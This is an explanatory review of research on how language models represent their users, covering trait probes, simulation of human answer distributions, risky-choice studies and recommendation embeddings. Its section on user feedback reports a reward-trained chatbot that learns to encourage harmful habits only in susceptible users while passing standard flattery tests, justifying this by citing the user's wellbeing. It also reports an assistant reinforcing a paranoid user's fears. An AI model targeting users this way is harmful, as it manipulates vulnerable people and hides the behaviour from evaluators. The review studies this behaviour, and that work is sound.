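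Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for four traits of the user inside Llama-2-Chat, Meta's 13-billion-parameter assistant. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which the user had a given age, gender, level of education or economic status. They ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the trait from the model's activity at the sentence's last word. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

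Language models playing a teenager or a pensioner may exaggerate, so real users are a harder test. Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them young and highly educated. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time. Over all turns, the probes were right 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women.

The model also uses the information the probes read. The researchers trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to reply, and steered the model along the directions these probes found. For each trait, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. When GPT-4 was given two replies steered towards different groups, it matched them to the right groups for at least 28 of the 30 questions.

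Chen and colleagues chose the four traits for their importance in society, so they could only find categories that people already have. One result suggests that the model stores more than these categories. It had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers steered it towards low economic status, it said there were no direct flights. A travel agent with a customer short of money might recommend the cheaper flight, but wouldn't conclude that there were no direct ones. The direction may therefore include how to answer poorer people as well as an estimate of the user's income. Alternatively, strong steering could have put the model into a state it would never enter by itself.

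The probes trained on the added sentence were slightly better at identifying traits, while those trained at the point of reply were better at changing the answers. This fits the first explanation, but the researchers steered the model at the point of reply, which gave the second set an advantage.

None of this shows that post-training created the user model. Estimating a writer's age or education also helps a base model predict what that person will write next. Chen and colleagues didn't test the base version of Llama 2. Metzgar used their method to study whether the same assistant distinguishes human partners from AI ones, and lists the effect of training with human ratings as a question for future research.

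Later studies have mostly found more ordinary categories. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes affect what models infer about users who don't state their group. Its probes read the model's activity when users introduce themselves and again after one, three and six more rounds, and "no information" is one of their possible outputs. A model that relies on stereotypes has a folk category along with some of its errors.

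Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders to extract a wider range of beliefs about users from a model's activity. The decoders did better than asking the model directly, and they predicted how its behaviour would change when the researchers edited its internal states. In one example, an assistant infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears, whereas a considerate person who noticed the paranoia would try to ease them. The assistant seems to be using an ordinary human category badly, although we can't tell from the example which stage of training is responsible.

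Persuasion is a more likely place to find a category that suits the model's own purposes. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes probes that detect the personality of the person being persuaded and whether the persuasion is working. Tracking whether it is working would be useful to any system rewarded for persuading. But the researchers chose both labels, and anyone reading the conversation could also notice that the person was being persuaded.

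### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how models trained for reward treat different people. In one setting, a chatbot acts as a therapist to users tempted to continue a harmful habit. Another language model plays the users and rates the replies. Most users rate honest advice highly, but susceptible ones prefer encouragement to continue. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot with the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to follow and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

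The chatbot, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, had notes on each user's character. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage those users' habits while still advising everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before the training.

This doesn't require a new category. The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and Llama 3 had presumably learned what those words mean from ordinary text. Training only had to connect those words to a different reply. Williams and colleagues had the same worry about their design, so they tried other ways of distinguishing susceptible users from the rest, in tests where half the users were susceptible.

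| What distinguishes susceptible users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Wording of the message, fairly obvious | To target them, faster than with notes on character |
| Wording of the message, hard to notice | To target them after two messages, but not reliably after one |
| Favourite colour, red rather than blue | To target them, faster than with notes on character |
| Nothing until the conversation develops | To give harmful replies to 75 per cent of them and 20 per cent of the others |

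Folk psychology doesn't suggest that people who like red want encouragement in their bad habits, so the model must have learned this from the ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that it learned more slowly from the notes that called users gullible because that description may make a model more careful. If so, the model already had the ordinary concept of gullibility, including the idea that one shouldn't take advantage of gullible people, and reward had to overcome that idea, while liking red had no such associations.

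The model could have learned a direct rule to encourage people who like red. It could also have inferred that these people are susceptible and chosen its reply on that basis. "Susceptible" would then mean something like "will reward encouragement", which describes what the model can get from a person and matters only to a system that pursues the reward. Even this category would be familiar to people, since con artists call such a person a mark.

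How the model treats people doesn't show where it divides them into groups either. Suppose it gives a user probability p of being susceptible. Encouragement raises the rating by 4 if the user is susceptible and lowers it by 2 if not, so it raises the expected rating when 4p > 2(1 − p), or when p is above 1/3. If users who aren't susceptible become stricter and lower the rating by 8, encouragement raises the expected rating only when p is above 2/3. A user with p = 0.5 would then get different advice, although the model's estimate of them hadn't changed. Williams and colleagues similarly expect the 75 and 20 per cent figures to depend on how common susceptible users are.

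The model also kept some of its earlier knowledge. When the researchers asked whether it is ever excusable to recommend drug use, it answered no. When they let a model trained this way write out its reasoning before replying to a susceptible user, it almost always justified its harmful advice by citing the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply. Still, the answer about drug use in general suggests that training changed how the model treated certain users more than what it knew about harm.

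Williams and colleagues measured only behaviour, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of such a model's internal categories before and after training. Researchers could find the direction for gullibility in the original model, train the model with favourite colour as the only clue to which users are susceptible, and check whether that direction now activates for users who like red. If it does, the model has linked the new clue to a category it already had. To test for a new category, they could train the model with several unrelated clues, such as colour for some users and home town for others. If the model then represented all the susceptible users with a shared state that matched no direction in the original model, that would be good evidence that reward had created a category.

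### The spread of human answers

Post-training can also change how well a model predicts groups of people. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, gave 45 models questions from 20 existing data sets, including surveys, moral dilemmas and gambles, and compared the percentages they predicted for each answer with those of real participants. The distance between two sets of percentages is half the sum of the differences, so 60/40 and 90/10 are 0.30 apart. A model's score on a question is

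S = 100 × (1 − d/D),

where d is the distance between the model's prediction and people's answers, and D is the average distance in that data set between people's answers and an even split. Perfect predictions score 100, and always predicting an even split scores 0 on average.

In this invented example, people are divided on one question and nearly agree on the other. D is the average of 0.10 and 0.45, or 0.275.

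| | People's answers | Base model predicts | Score | Assistant predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive question | 60/40 | 55/45 | 82 | 90/10 | −9 |
| Near-consensus | 95/5 | 70/30 | 9 | 95/5 | 100 |

Both models average 45, but they are good at opposite things. Hu and colleagues found this kind of difference in 13 pairs of base models and their post-trained versions. Post-training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, and the benefit fell steadily as people disagreed more (r = −0.94). It disappeared at a level of disagreement equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24 between two options. On the most divisive questions, the base models were better.

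The researchers estimate that post-training added 6.5 points directly, probably because models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by making their predictions narrower. They attribute the narrowing to training for reward, which favours concentrating on one answer that scores well, whereas training on text penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything people really write.

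A common form of reward training makes this precise. It also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, and the best result is then

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/λ),

where p(x) is the base model's probability for answer x, r(x) is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives two answers 60 and 40 per cent, the first earns 1 more in reward, and λ is 0.5. The odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11, so the new split is 92 to 8. The model needs only its old probabilities and the rewards to do this, so its answers can narrow without any change in how it represents people.

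The way Hu and colleagues collected predictions gives some support to this explanation. For base models, they used the probabilities of the letters that stood for the answers. They asked post-trained models to state percentages, because those matched people's answers much better than the same models' letter probabilities did. At least some information about the spread of answers must therefore survive post-training, even where the letter probabilities don't show it. But the comparison between base and post-trained models then depends on the two methods as well as the training.

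Centaur, which was trained on participants' choices, and a general assistant both started from Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant scored 16.6 and Centaur 8.5, and both did better than the base model. The assistant was strongest where people agreed, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict disagreement. The two were trained on different data and with different aims, so we can't say which difference caused these results.

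All these scores are modest. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8. Letting models reason for longer changed their scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction, even though reasoning made predictions about gambles much more rational in the study by Liu and colleagues. The two results are compatible because many SimBench questions have no rational answer for predictions to move towards.

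Even the best models often did worse than guessing an even split of answers on questionnaires about manipulative attitudes and belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training stops models from reproducing such views. If so, a model could still represent conspiracy theorists accurately but not answer as they would. To test this, researchers could compare base and post-trained models on these questionnaires alone, then look for the missing answers in the post-trained models' internal activity.

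### Reasoning models and gambles

Studies of risky choice compare conversational assistants with models trained to reason at length. To explain why reasoning models prefer the gamble with the higher expected value, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each model's choices and to people's. In the table, σ describes how someone values larger amounts and γ how they weigh probabilities. Both are 1 for someone who follows expected value. β, capped at 1,000, measures how consistently the chooser takes the option they value more.

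| Chooser | σ | γ | β for gains | β for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 0.84 | 0.75 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 0.88 | 0.81 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two Qwen models have almost the same σ and γ, which describe how a model values money and weighs probabilities, but the mathematical one chooses far more consistently. This suggests that training changed how the model turns its preferences into choices and left the preferences much the same. In the Olmo pair, σ and γ changed as well. However, the table is better evidence about consistency than about preferences. Many combinations of σ and γ would lead a model to always make the same choices in three pairs of gambles, so those choices give little information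 about either value. Another version of the theory fitted people's choices about as well with σ at 0.04 and γ at 0.13.

The models' choices also depended on how the researchers presented a gamble. In some trials, they replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payouts. All the leading models then chose less by expected value and more like people, but the conversational ones changed much more. Changing the format of a problem can therefore make a conversational model's choices more human-like without any new training.

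The difference between the two kinds of model may not come from reward. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the open models saved after each stage of post-training. They found that neither training on preferred answers nor rewarding correct ones had a systematic effect. They suggest that the difference comes from an earlier stage, in which models learn to reproduce example answers. The study measured only the models' own choices, which don't show how the models represent other people.

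### Recommendation systems

A recommendation system predicts what people will watch, read or buy, and its developers often train it to hold users' attention. Many such systems give each user and each film a list of numbers, called an embedding, and estimate how much the user will like the film by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If a user has the numbers (2, 1), a film with (1, 0) scores 2 and a film with (0, 1) scores 1.

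The individual numbers in an embedding needn't correspond to anything a person would name. If we rotate all the lists by 45 degrees, the user becomes (0.71, 2.12) and the films become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but the scores are still 2 and 1. Training a system only to get the scores right therefore doesn't favor using one number for liking comedies and another for liking long films. Rotation doesn't change the distances between users, so they are a better guide to which people the system treats as alike.

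*Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a language model that takes an embedding as part of its prompt and can turn a user's embedding into a written profile of their preferences. The profile is easier to understand than the embedding, but it can only use categories that have names. For example, a system might group people who will watch one more episode if it starts within five seconds, and a profile about their love of crime dramas would leave out that habit. To find out how much is missing, researchers could predict each user's choices from the profile alone and compare the accuracy with that of predictions from the original embedding.

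Williams and colleagues cite earlier research showing that recommendation systems trained on feedback can have incentives to influence their users. There seems to be little published work on whether such systems form their own categories of people. Companies could test this fairly cheaply because they already have fixed records of what people watched, for how long and how they rated it. They could train one system on these records to predict ratings and another to predict how long people keep watching, then compare which users each system places close together. Two systems trained for the same goal from different random starting points would also differ somewhat, so only a larger difference would be evidence that the goal had changed the categories.
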